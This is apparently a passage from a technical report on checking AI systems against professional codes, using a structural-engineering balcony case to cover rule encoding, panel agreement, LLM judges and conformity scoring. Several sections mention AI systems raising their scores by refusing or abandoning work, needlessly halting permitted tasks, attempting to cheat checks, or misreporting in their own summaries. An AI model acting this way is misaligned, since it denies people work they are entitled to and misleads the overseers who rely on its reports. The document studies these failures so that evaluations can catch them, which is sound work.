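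Comparing verdicts is therefore more useful than comparing code. Two encoders can encode N1 separately and run both versions on all eight sets of answers, or on all 27 if facts can be unknown. For a larger model, a program can generate the cases, including extra cases on either side of each threshold. Some differences will come from mistakes that the encoders can correct themselves. Others will come from different readings of the text, such as when one encoder follows the letter of a norm and the other follows its purpose, and the profession needs to resolve those.

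### Checking the model against practitioners

Encoders can agree and still be wrong, like the teams that shared a mistaken idea about fraud. The evaluator therefore has to compare the model's verdicts with practitioners' verdicts on held-out cases, which nobody used to write the rules. Most of the questions in GenEth's test were not held out.

For the balcony norms, the judges should be practising structural engineers who took no part in the encoding. A panel of five to seven is probably enough to distinguish one person's unusual opinion from a real division among engineers. Each engineer reads the case facts and the Code, then chooses one of the four verdicts the model can return, before seeing the model's verdict or talking to the others.

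The cases should include both easy and borderline ones. Almost any model would do well on easy cases alone, but they are needed because borderline cases reveal little about how the model handles ordinary work. A good way to make borderline cases is to change one fact at a time. For example, the supports might carry 95% or 105% of the prescribed load, the client might reply "we'll look at it later", or the engineer in charge might be on holiday when the message arrives.

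Percentage agreement can be misleading when most cases have the same answer. Suppose two engineers judge 100 cases under N1, all of them either "violated" or "complied":

| | Engineer B: violated | Engineer B: complied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A: violated | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Engineer A: complied | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 88 cases, which sounds impressive. But if each had picked ten violations at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

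κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two engineers have a kappa of (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, so they achieved only a third of the possible improvement over chance. Of the 16 cases that at least one of them called a violation, both called four a violation.

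Kappa depends heavily on the mix of cases. If each engineer had found 50 violations and they had still agreed on 88 cases, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.76. Kappa is also unstable when violations are rare. In the original example, agreeing on just two more cases, one violation and one non-violation, would raise it from 0.33 to 0.44. An evaluator should publish the full table alongside kappa and compare kappas only when they come from the same cases.

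The engineers' agreement with each other is a reasonable target for the model. If they reach a kappa of 0.6 among themselves, a model that reaches 0.6 with them does about as well as another engineer would. The evaluator also needs to count false accusations and missed violations separately, because the profession may care much more about one than the other.

When the panel splits, the evaluator should ask each engineer which fact would change their answer, because they may have pictured different situations. If two assumed that construction was about to start and three that it was a year away, the case description lacks a fact, and the evaluator can add it and ask again. If they agree on the facts but disagree about what "appropriate" covers, the best-supported verdict is "undetermined", and the model is right only if it returns that verdict. Discarding split cases would raise the agreement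 figure, because those are the cases in which the model is most likely to give a definite verdict without good grounds.

The engineers can discuss the case afterwards, which may produce a new factor for the model. But the evaluator should keep their original answers, since any later agreement may only reflect deference to the most senior engineer.

### Language models as encoders

All this takes a lot of expert time, so evaluators will want language models to write the rules. VerifierBench tests a closely related skill. A language model receives the instructions and software environment for a task, such as handling a bank customer's request, and writes a program to check other agents' solutions. The program has to accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. Yin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 222 tasks, with 4,993 hidden test cases:

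| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid solutions accepted | 21.1% | 70.2% |
| Invalid solutions rejected | 79.2% | 96.3% |
| Overall score (sum of the two, minus 100) | 10.6 | 62.1 |

A program that rejected everything would have an overall score of 0. Every AI model's programs were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Even the programs from GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest score, accepted only 67.4% of valid solutions. A model of professional norms with the same flaw would flag AI systems for violations they hadn't committed.

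Most of these errors came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, valid or not. For nine of the models, such programs produced 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections in the records that Yin and colleagues analysed. In a separate batch of programs written by GPT-6 Astra, about a third rejected every solution. For one banking task, the program's list of permitted tools left out a harmless one for looking up a customer's past disputes, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. In the balcony case, a program that recognised only emails as notification would likewise wrongly reject a system that phoned the engineer.

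The language models had tried to test their programs. In some of the cases that Yin and colleagues examined closely, the tests used only solutions that the mistaken check allowed. In others, the language model submitted its program even though no valid solution had ever passed. Yin and colleagues suggest testing with valid solutions that differ in something the task leaves open, such as which permitted tool they use, but they haven't measured how well this works.

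A test set needs misconduct and plenty of good conduct, in as many forms as practitioners would accept. Testing only with misconduct would not show whether the model also rejects good conduct. On tasks that involved changing the state of a system, the programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol caught every attempt to cheat but accepted only 23% of valid solutions.

The evaluator can check the test set by mutation testing, which Yin and colleagues applied to their reference programs. The evaluator changes one condition in a working model and checks whether the verdict on any test case changes. If the encoder deletes the "danger" condition from N1 and no verdict changes, the set has no case in which a client overrules a harmless remark.

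VerifierBench doesn't cover professional norms, and its tasks have clearer requirements than most codes of ethics. Language models may do worse on such a code, but may do better if an engineer corrects their drafts.

Negated conditionals need particular care. Suppose a firm's guidance reads, "It is not the case that the system must notify the building department whenever a client overrules a warning." This denies a general duty, but a careless translation, "if the client overrules a warning, the system must not notify the department", creates a prohibition. The model would then return "violated" for a system that notified the department after a client overruled a warning. A word-for-word translation into classical logic is also wrong. If p is "the client overrules a warning" and q is "the system must notify the department", ¬(p → q) is equivalent to p ∧ ¬q, so the rule would assert that the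 client has overruled a warning even in cases where the client accepted it.

GPT-4o had trouble with phrases such as "denies neurological deficits" when reading patients' notes. Writing rules is a different task, but this is still a good reason to test every "not", "unless" and "only if" in a machine-written rule. Each should have at least one test case in which the condition holds and one in which it doesn't. For the firm's guidance, the useful case is a system that notifies the department voluntarily, with the client's consent.

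A report to Jersey's States Assembly (2026) describes language models on their own as unreliable for working out how legislation applies to given facts. Using one to draft rules is safer than using it to judge each case, because people can test the rules before anyone relies on them.

### When the guideline changes

A model that has passed all these tests can become wrong if the profession amends its guideline. Each norm record should therefore include the version of its source and the dates that version was in force, and each verdict should include the model version that produced it. When a source changes, the encoder uses the records to find the norms that came from it, rewrites them, and repeats the logical checks and test cases for the whole model.

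Changing one norm can change the verdicts on others, so checking only the rewritten norm isn't enough. Suppose NSPE amended section II.1.a so that the duty to notify began as soon as the engineer discovered a danger. The encoder would delete "client overrules its warning" from the triggers of N1 and N2. If the client accepted a warning and the system told no engineer, the verdict on N1 would change from "not applicable" to "violated". Some verdicts on N3, the duty of confidence, would also change, although its text had not. A system that wrote to the building department without consent after the client had accepted the warning would violate N3 under the old Code, but the amended Code could require that message.

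The encoder should be able to trace each changed verdict to the amendment, and any change that can't be traced to it is probably a mistake. The amendment can also make the engineers' answers to some test cases out of date, so the panel has to judge those cases again. Otherwise, the updated model would fail tests that still reflect the old Code.

An evaluator should judge a system's conduct by the version of the guideline in force at the time. If a system followed last year's guideline last year, its verdict stands even if the guideline has since changed. But if the model encoded the guideline incorrectly, any verdicts that depended on the error were wrong from the start. The evaluator then has to run the stored traces through the corrected model and publish any verdicts that change, including those that had made a system look better than it was.

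## Turning AI behaviour into facts the model can judge

The decision table for N1 depends on whether the client overruled the warning, whether people are in danger, and whether the system notified the engineer in charge in time. A trace contains emails, tool calls and opened files, each with a time, and somebody has to turn them into case facts before the rules can run. A mistake at this step can produce a wrong verdict even if every rule is right.

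### Log entries and interpretations

N1 seems to need only three facts. But if notifying means sending a message that identifies the balcony and describes the danger, it needs eight:

| Case fact | How the evaluator establishes it |
|---|---|
| The client replied to the warning | Mail log |
| The reply rejects the warning | Reading the reply |
| The supports carry less than the prescribed load | Calculation from the drawing |
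| The system sent a message to the engineer in charge | Mail log |
| It sent the message before it opened another drawing | Times in the log |
| The message identifies the balcony | Reading the message |
| The message states that the supports will not carry the expected load | Reading the message |
| The message states that people could be hurt | Reading the message |

A program can look up the mail entries and times and calculate the load. The other four facts depend on what somebody's words mean, so a person or a language model has to interpret those words.

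Log entries can be misleading too. A call to the email tool shows only that the system tried to send something. If the mail server returned an error, the engineer received nothing, so the program also has to check the server's response. Comparing a patient's record before and after is a safer way to find out whether the system changed it than looking for an update command. The system's own account is poor evidence, so even if the system reports in its closing summary that it notified the engineer, the program should still check the log for the message.

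*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents follow written procedures, and tied every scored item to an event in the trace or a file the agent produced. It used a fixed check wherever a rule could express the requirement reliably and a language model for the rest. It also replayed the checks on traces already collected, to find any that never fired, gave unstable results or failed because of a difference in format. An evaluator of professional norms can do the same with little effort. This might reveal, for example, that a check for "opened another drawing" recognises only one file type and misses every drawing in another format.

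Facts that need interpretation are easier to establish when the question is narrow. Suppose an AI system answers patients' questions about a new drug. To answer "Did it warn the patient?", readers must decide what counts as a warning, and they may well disagree. "Did it tell the patient not to drive after taking the drug?" has a much clearer answer, and the decision model can contain the rule that telling the patient this counts as a warning.

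Tone is harder to turn into facts. An evaluator could check whether the system threatened the patient with a consequence or repeated its advice after a refusal, but a message can be coercive without either. So the evaluator probably has to ask people for an overall judgement and enter "unknown" when they disagree. A language model that finds dates and names reliably may still miss coercion, so the evaluator has to test it for that separately, on messages that people have already judged.

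### Test cases with known answers

To check whether the facts are right, the evaluator needs cases whose correct answers are already known. The usual method is to vary which of a norm's conditions are met. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of SOPBench, builds its test cases this way. In one example, an agent at a motor vehicle office may book a driving test only if the user is old enough, is eligible for the test and has asked for a valid time slot. These three conditions give eight combinations, only one of which permits the booking. A language model writes a user's details and request to fit a chosen combination, and a program containing the same rules determines what the agent should do.

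The program then monitors the agent and records a violation if the agent acts when the conditions don't hold. It also compares the final database with the one that correct conduct would have produced. It checks the order of the steps too, because an agent that books a test for an eligible user without checking anything leaves the same record as one that checked first.

In the balcony case, the evaluator controls the situation but not the system's conduct. Each run can start just after the warning, with the evaluator deciding whether the client accepts it and whether the danger is real. N1 requires a notice only in the version where the client rejects a warning about a real danger. The other three versions are needed to catch a system that reports in every case. If the client has accepted the warning, for instance, a system that writes to the building department anyway may violate N3, the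 duty of confidence.

Testing the fact-reading step requires complete traces, in which the evaluator has also decided what the system did. Eight facts allow up to 256 combinations, but nine traces are enough to start with. In the first, all eight facts are true and the verdict is "complied". In each of the others, the evaluator sets one fact to false, along with any that depend on it. If the system sent no message, for example, nothing about the message's content can be true. Setting the client's reply, the client's rejection of the warning or the weakness of the supports to false should give "not applicable", and setting any of the other five to false should give "violated". If a verdict is wrong, the evaluator knows which fact to examine first.

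The known answer for a trace is reliable only if the text contains the facts it is supposed to have, so somebody has to check each one. A language model asked to write a refusal may produce "Thanks, please proceed", which could mean that the client accepts the warning and wants the design changed. Engineers should write some of the replies themselves, because a real developer is more likely to write "let's not hold up the permit over this" than "I overrule your warning".

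### A language model reads and a program decides

Once the facts are in a fixed form, a program can apply the rules to them. In MedDEx, the treatment-planning framework, the language model chooses each value from a list, which includes "unknown" for several items, such as the type of tumour. The model reports evidence, and the program draws the conclusions. In lung cancer staging, for example, the model reports the size of the tumour and where the cancer has spread, and the program works out the stage. An evaluator can follow the same principle by asking the language model who received a message and what the message contained, but never whether the system complied.

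Lu and colleagues compared this arrangement with a single language model that received the same guideline and applied it by itself:

| Benchmark | Base model | Language model applies the guideline | Program applies the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEGA-CDP | Qwen3-8B | 83.17% | 96.29% |
| MEGA-CDP | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.31% | 92.24% |
| MedGUIDE | Qwen3-8B | 68.77% | 69.70% |
| MedGUIDE | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.65% | 69.25% |

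With Qwen3-8B, using a program removed more than three-quarters of the disagreements between the conclusion and the reference on MEGA-CDP, but on MedGUIDE it raised the share of right choices by less than one point.

The difference comes from what is left to decide after the rules have run. On MEGA-CDP, the answer is the conclusion at the end of a path through the guideline, so a program that starts from the right facts usually reaches it. On MedGUIDE, the rules can leave several options open, and the language model then chooses among them, a step that judging conduct doesn't require.

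Lu and colleagues compiled the rules from the decision trees that came with MEGA-CDP, so the 13-point gain on that benchmark shows only that a program follows a tree more faithfully than a language model does, not that the treatments are right. Both language models are also small, so the gain may shrink considerably with stronger ones.

Better prompts did not close the gap for the small models. In another test, the language model and the program received identical facts about lung cancer patients and had to choose one of nine treatment scenarios. Given only the list of scenarios, the language model matched the scenario in the clinician's plan in 38.3% of cases. Adding the guideline's entry rules word for word raised this to 59.5%, and also asking for step-by-step reasoning gave 58.3%. The program reached 79.9%. Nearly all of its advantage came from patients whose cancer had spread, for whom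 applying the rules means answering several questions in a fixed order. For the other patients, the best prompt was about four percentage points behind the program.

But the program depends heavily on its inputs. When Lu and colleagues kept the program the same and replaced the structured facts with a free-text summary and a stage guessed by the language model, agreement on the scenario fell from 67.0% to 24.7%. An evaluator with limited time should therefore spend more time checking the facts than refining the rules.

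### Splitting requirements into atomic facts

MedDEx steers a system while it works, whereas *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division of labour to judge what AI agents have done. A language model splits the user's request into small requirements and lists the "atomic facts" needed to check them, each answerable with yes, no or a single value. A program reads numbers, dates and labels directly from the tools' output. The language model answers the remaining questions one at a time, seeing only the relevant part of the trace for each. It also writes the requirements in Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs, and a solver called Z3 checks whether the facts satisfy them all.

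In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and, if the trip involves a flight, a hotel booking that starts on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The budget check passes because 750 ≤ 800. The date check requires the hotel booking to start no earlier than the day of arrival, but it starts a day before, so the run fails.

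That verdict is right, but the formula doesn't quite match the user's request. It would also pass a hotel booking from 18 March, which would leave the traveller without a room for two nights. The solver cannot detect this error, because a formal proof guarantees only that the verdict follows from the facts and the formula, not that the formula matches the request.

Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of judging ordinary runs by seven AI agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge in each case. Agent-SafetyBench tests whether agents avoid harm when using tools, and VitaBench tests whether they respect a user's requirements in tasks such as ordering food and booking travel. Averaged over the seven agents, the judge's accuracy was:

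| Method | Agent-SafetyBench | VitaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judges the run directly | 59.9% | 66.2% |
| Same, with the trace in structured form | 65.3% | 67.3% |
| Language model writes a Python script to check the run | 66.4% | 69.8% |
| FormalJudge | 76.2% | 74.8% |

FormalJudge scores about 16 points higher than direct judging on one benchmark and nearly 9 points higher on the other. Structured traces alone account for only a small part of the gain, so splitting up the question and leaving the logic to a solver seem to help. A quarter of the verdicts are still wrong. Zhou and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to the language model, which sometimes splits a request wrongly or misreads the trace.

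A verdict counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the reference label, which was set by a majority vote of three language models. One of the three was Claude Opus 4.5, which was also the judge in every method tested, and according to an appendix it labelled VitaBench alone. Claude's part in the labelling doesn't explain FormalJudge's lead, since all the methods shared that judge and direct judging is closest to how the labels were made. But nobody knows how often FormalJudge would agree with people, so an evaluator of professional conduct would need to compare its verdicts with those of the profession.

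### Reading "must" and "may"

Some case facts are about what someone required or allowed. For example, N3 depends on whether the client consented to disclosure, and the firm may have told the system when it could write to the building department. To read such facts, a language model has to interpret words like "must" and "may", and two studies from 2025 found that GPT-4o did this unreliably.

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked language models whether each of 445 sentences about everyday matters expressed a duty. GPT-4o answered yes for 2% of the sentences, and for 98% once the researchers had added "must", "should" or a similar expression. Such wording also influences people, but less. On an obligation scale from 0 to 5, the reworded sentences scored an average of 3.33 from people and 4.90 from GPT-4o.

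The opposite mistake, missing a real duty described without any of these words, is just as important for an evaluator. People gave such sentences an average of 3.11, and GPT-4o gave them 0.30. A model like this could treat a developer's "you must see the view from this balcony" as an instruction and fail to recognise "we'd rather this stayed between us" as a refusal of consent.

Park and colleagues mainly asked whether a sentence was "deontic", a word a linguist might reasonably apply to any sentence with "must" in it. However, they found the same pattern when they asked explicitly about obligation. They report that worked examples combined with reasoning reduced the bias.

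Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested inferences between such words. One is that an obligatory act is also permitted. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o accepted this inference in only 56.67% of cases, yet it always accepted the logically equivalent one, that an act which isn't permitted isn't obligatory. The phrasing explains part of the inconsistency. Some questions expressed permission as "you can choose to", and GPT-4o declined, as many people would, to conclude that people who must look after their health can choose whether to do so. Accuracy rose to 81.67% when the prompt included an example of each type of inference.

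Newer models may do better on both tests, but an evaluator can avoid the second problem by leaving the inference to the program. The language model reports that the engineer instructed the system to write to the department, and a rule derives that the system was allowed to do so. The first problem is harder to avoid, because somebody still has to decide whether a sentence was an instruction. The test traces should therefore include sentences that use "must" without imposing a duty, and sentences that impose a duty without using "must".

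### How small reading errors add up

Suppose a language model reads each of the eight facts for N1 correctly 97% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that it reads all eight correctly is:

0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78

At 97% accuracy per fact, about 22 in every 100 traces would therefore contain at least one wrong fact. For all eight facts to be right in 95% of traces, accuracy on each fact would have to be about 99.4%.

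Whether the mistakes are independent has a limited effect. In the worst case, where no two mistakes occur in the same trace, all eight facts would be right in 1 − 8 × 0.03 = 76% of traces. If the mistakes always occurred together, the figure would be 97%. Giving the language model fewer facts to judge helps more. If a program establishes four of the facts without error, the chance that all eight are right rises to 0.97⁴, or about 89%.

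The verdict can be right even when a fact is wrong. If the client accepted the warning, N1 doesn't apply, so misreading the system's message to the engineer doesn't change the verdict. So 78% is the lowest share of correct verdicts to expect under these assumptions, provided the rules are right.

MedDEx's staging results show the same effect in real records. A lung cancer stage combines three categories: T for the tumour, N for the lymph nodes and M for distant spread. With Qwen2.5-7B and English records, MedDEx got T right in 52.49% of cases, N in 70.79% and M in 67.43%. It got all three right in 26.90%, close to the 25.1% expected if errors were independent. When the language model assigned the categories itself, it got all three right in only 8.08% of cases. Independent errors would have given 4.4%, so its errors tended to occur in the same records.

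Because an evaluator can't prevent every misreading, the language model should record the passage that supports each fact it reports. An engineer who disputes a verdict can then find the sentence in the client's email that the model took for a refusal. Lu and colleagues point out that storing the result of each step similarly lets a reader trace a wrong plan to a misread record, a wrong stage or a wrong choice of scenario.

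### Correcting the violation rate

Misread facts also distort the overall violation rate. An evaluator can correct for this by having engineers judge a sample of the traces by hand. The sample gives two figures. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the automated verdicts flag, and specificity is the share of other cases that they rightly leave unflagged. If *θ* is the true violation rate, the observed rate *p* consists of real violations that were caught and false accusations:

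p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that act as judges:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed violation rate of 12%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8.2%.

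A set of 1,000 cases would contain about 82 real violations, of which the evaluator flags 74. It also flags 46 of the 918 cases without a violation, which brings the total to the observed 120. More than a third of the flags are therefore false. The formula improves the estimate for the whole set but can't identify which flags are false, so anyone who wants to act on a single verdict still has to check that trace.

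*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula works only if the verdicts are better than random guessing. Otherwise, its denominator is zero or negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. The result can also be negative if the observed rate is lower than the rate of false accusations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to correct a classifier's count of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, and set negative results to zero.

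When violations are rare, the corrected rate depends mostly on specificity. If the true specificity in the example were 93% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be 6.0%; at 97%, it would be 10.3%. Changing the sensitivity by five points up or down moves the corrected rate by only about half a point. A specificity of 95% estimated from 100 cases in which engineers found no violation has a standard error of about two points, so the evaluator needs several hundred such cases for a precise estimate. The published rate should have a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty.

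The sample must also be separate from the traces that give the observed rate, a condition in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). The error rates must be the same in both sets, which they won't be if the evaluator tests the fact-reading step on short, clear traces and then applies it to long ones. The formula allows only two outcomes, so the evaluator has to report "undetermined" verdicts separately.

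*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers a method that starts with the violation rate people found in the sample and adjusts it by the difference in the automated rate between the sample and the remaining traces. This avoids dividing by a small number. For example, if engineers found violations in 9% of the sample, and the automated rate was 13% in the sample and 12% in the remaining traces, the full adjustment gives 9 + (12 − 13) = 8%. The method can apply only part of the adjustment when that gives a more precise estimate.

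When comparing AI systems, an evaluator can measure sensitivity and specificity on one system and reuse them in the Rogan–Gladen formula for the others, but only if the automated verdicts are equally accurate for all of them. Suppose the evaluator measured a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on a system that writes short, plain messages. A second system buries its warnings in long reports, so the language model misses more of them and specificity falls to 90%, while sensitivity stays at 90%. Both systems have an observed violation rate of 12%. Reusing the first system's figures would give both a corrected rate of 8.2%, but the second system's true rate is 0.02 / 0.80, or 2.5%.

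## Scoring conformity and interpreting the score

Suppose an evaluator runs the balcony reviewer 200 times. In 50 runs, a client overrules a warning about a real danger, so N1 applies, and in 10 of those the system fails to tell the engineer in charge. The violation rate is 5% of all runs but 20% of the runs where N1 applies. Choosing the denominator is one of several decisions an evaluator makes when turning verdicts into a conformity score, a number that summarises many cases.

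### What to divide by

As with the traffic rules, the rate among relevant cases, here 20%, is usually the better figure, because the other 150 runs don't show whether the system follows N1. The evaluator could reduce the rate across all runs from 5% to 1% by adding 800 runs with agreeable clients. *AgentCIScope* (2026), a test of whether AI agents leak private information, avoids this problem by counting a task towards a provision only if the task contains information that the provision governs.

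The score also depends on whether it counts prompts or rules. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, scored language models against written policies, including OpenAI's published specification for its own models, and tested each rule with four prompts. GPT-4o violated the specification's mandatory rules on 36% of the prompts, but it violated 71% of those rules at least once. The 71% figure would probably rise with more prompts per rule, so it is comparable only between systems that took the same test.

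The score should also account for undetermined verdicts. If 6 of the 50 relevant runs were undetermined, leaving them out would give 10 violations in 44, or 23%. The actual rate could be from 20% to 32%, depending on how many of the 6 were violations. The evaluator should publish that range, because undetermined cases are unlikely to be a random sample, since a system that writes vague messages will produce more of them.

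Fifty runs are also a small sample. The Wilson score interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs in which the norm applied, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.2 and n = 50, the formula gives (0.238 ± 0.117) / 1.077, or about 11% to 33%.

The more familiar interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when violations are rare. For a system with no violations in 50 runs, it goes from 0% to 0%, which implies certainty, while the Wilson interval goes from 0% to 7%. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the familiar 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 data points, and less often with fewer. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and *How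 to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also uses the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results.

The Wilson formula assumes that the runs are independent, but the 50 runs might be five scenarios repeated ten times each. If every repeat of a scenario ended the same way, the evaluator would effectively have one violation in five runs, and the interval would be about 4% to 62%. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests language models in games, and its intervals were typically about four times as wide when they allowed for repetition. So writing more scenarios is usually a better use of effort than repeating the same ones.

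### Systems that score well by doing nothing

N1 applies only after a client has overruled a warning, so a reviewer that never warns can't violate it. The evaluator can prevent this by starting each run just after the warning, or by adding a norm that requires the warning.

Refusing to work affects the score differently depending on the type of norm. A system that stops and tells nobody violates an obligation such as N1, but it complies with a prohibition such as N3 because it reveals nothing. A system can therefore score well on a list made up mostly of prohibitions by doing nothing.

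*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen AI systems on 555 customer-management tasks, of which 165 included something the system must not do or change. The systems broke none of these prohibitions in 91.2% of their 2,640 attempts at those tasks, but met all of a task's requirements in only 66.8%. In 24.4% of the attempts, the system did nothing forbidden but failed to meet all the requirements. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a forbidden action may be absent because the system rejected it, failed to act at all, or did not have access to the tool at the relevant moment.

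Rhodes and Singer exclude refusals from their main score and acknowledge that selective refusal can therefore raise it. To test the effect, they also scored the models with every refusal counted as a violation. On OpenAI's specification, this lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet by 2.9 points and GPT-4o's by 1.3, narrowing the gap between them from 12.8 points to 11.2. The change was small because these models declined fewer than 5% of the prompts.

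With more refusals, whether they are counted can determine which version scores better. Suppose a new version of the balcony reviewer abandons 30 of the 50 relevant runs without telling anyone and violates N1 in 2 of the other 20. Leaving out the abandoned runs gives a violation rate of 10%, half that of the old version. Counting them as violations gives 64%, which is the right figure for N1 because the engineer never heard about the danger in those runs.

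Violations may also fall only because the system is doing less. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a program that blocks an AI agent's actions when they would break a written policy. In 456 simulated retail conversations, the program cut violations from 188 to 40, while the agent changed almost as many records as before (1.28 per conversation, down from 1.34). On airline tasks, however, the agent changed only a third as many records with the program, so inactivity could explain part of any improvement there.

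The evaluator should score needless restriction separately, as the share of permitted work that the system withheld. Suppose the balcony reviewer needlessly halts the project to wait for an engineer in 45 of the 150 runs where N1 doesn't apply. Its over-restriction rate is 30%, which the evaluator should publish beside the 20% violation rate. Stopping to ask a question isn't needless restriction if the system lacks a fact it needs. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) criticises common measures of task success because they make an agent look worse for asking, whether or not the question was warranted.

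It can be hard to establish what was permitted. *NOMOS* replayed its program's rules on conversations that had run without the program, and a separately written set of rules agreed with all 228 airline refusals and 153 of the 159 retail refusals. But a language model given the full policy and the conversations classified 21 of 43 blocked airline actions and 36 of 66 blocked retail actions as permitted. This second check covered only conversations in which the agent had completed its task, where a refusal is more likely to be a mistake.

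A simple way to test a scoring method is to apply it to systems that exercise no judgement. R-Judge, a benchmark in which language models label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, uses the F1 score. According to *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690, better than five of the 21 models tested. If accuracy were calculated separately for safe and unsafe records and then averaged, that program would score only 0.5, the same as guessing. For the balcony norms, the evaluator could score one imaginary system that does nothing, one that refuses every job and one that reports every drawing to everybody. If any of them does well, the scoring method is faulty.

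### Combining several norms

Suppose systems A and B each complete 100 runs in which two norms apply. One is N1, which counts as major. The other is the derived duty to preserve calculations, which counts as minor. System A violates N1 in 4 runs and always keeps its calculations. System B never violates N1 but discards its calculations in 30 runs. Which one did better depends on how the evaluator combines the verdicts:

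| Method | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must hold: share of runs without any violation | 96% | 70% | A |
| Weighted sum: major norm 5, minor norm 1.5 | 96.9% | 93.1% | A |
| Worst violation in any run | Major | Minor | B |
| Strict ranking: major violations first, minor ones only to break a tie | 4 major, 0 minor | 0 major, 30 minor | B |

Requiring a run to keep every norm makes sense when any failure spoils the job. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, an agent charged a customer twice for a $15.50 purchase. Its reply, its actions and their order all passed, and only the check on the final records showed that the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. This method also counts a leak that breaks both N3 and N4 as one failed run. But scores fall as the list of norms grows. A system that keeps each of 20 norms 99% of the time would pass only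 about 82% of runs if its failures were independent. The method also scores a lost calculation the same as silence about a dangerous balcony.

A weighted sum avoids that, but someone has to choose the weights. The 5 and 1.5 in the table come from Rhodes and Singer, who give the higher weight to rules worded with "must" or "shall" and the lower one to rules worded with "should". Their score is:

score = 1 − (sum of weight × average violation) / (sum of weights)

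For system A this is 1 − (4 × 5) / (100 × 6.5), or 96.9%. The policy's wording determines which weight a rule gets but not how large the weights are, and it doesn't always reflect how serious a rule is. For example, NSPE's Code uses "shall" for both confidentiality and the duty to notify, so the method would give them the same weight.

Rhodes and Singer tried every ratio between the two weights from one to seven, and the ranking of their language models didn't change. An evaluator should do the same, but the result can depend on the range tested. System A stays ahead of system B at every ratio up to seven but falls behind once N1 has more than 7.5 times the weight of the minor norm.

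Scoring a system only by its worst violation is reasonable when one breach should disqualify it. This method is too coarse for most comparisons, because a system that kept silent once gets the same result as one that kept silent in every run.

Under strict ranking, no number of minor successes can make up for a major breach. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) uses strict ranking to choose a path for a self-driving car that comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision ranks above making progress, which ranks above staying in lane. Each path gets a penalty for each rule, listed in the order of the rules. A path that leaves the lane briefly has penalties of 0, 1 and 1, and comes first. One that stays in lane but makes little progress has 0, 5 and 0, and comes fourth. A path that ends in a collision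 has 1, 4 and 0, and comes last. Adding up the penalties would treat the collision as no worse than the slow progress, because both paths would total 5.

Strict ranking can also give too much weight to tiny differences. Halder and colleagues note that costs of 3.005 and 100 would rank above costs of 3.006 and 2, because the second cost is ignored when the first costs differ. Differences in violation counts can also be due to chance. If systems A and B were equally likely to violate N1, all four violations would still fall on the same system about 12% of the time. The evaluator should collect more runs before using N1 to rank them.

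Strict ranking suits professional norms best where the profession has ranked them, as NSPE's Code does by putting the duty to notify above confidentiality. Otherwise the evaluator should publish the violation rate for each norm and leave the ranking to someone entitled to decide it. Rhodes and Singer similarly decline to set the weights for combining their different measures because they have no authority to do so, but a company choosing a system for its own use has that authority.

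### Degrees of compliance

Graded compliance gives partial credit, for example for a notice that arrives an hour late. This seems fairer than a yes-or-no verdict and shows gradual improvement. It would also distinguish a message that describes the danger but omits the risk to people from one that omits the balcony altogether.

However, the size of the partial credit is arbitrary. Rhodes and Singer count a "marginal" answer as half a violation, a weight that no professional body has endorsed. If 50 cases include 6 violations and 8 marginal answers, the violation rate is 20%. It would be 12% if marginal answers counted as compliance and 28% if they counted as violations.

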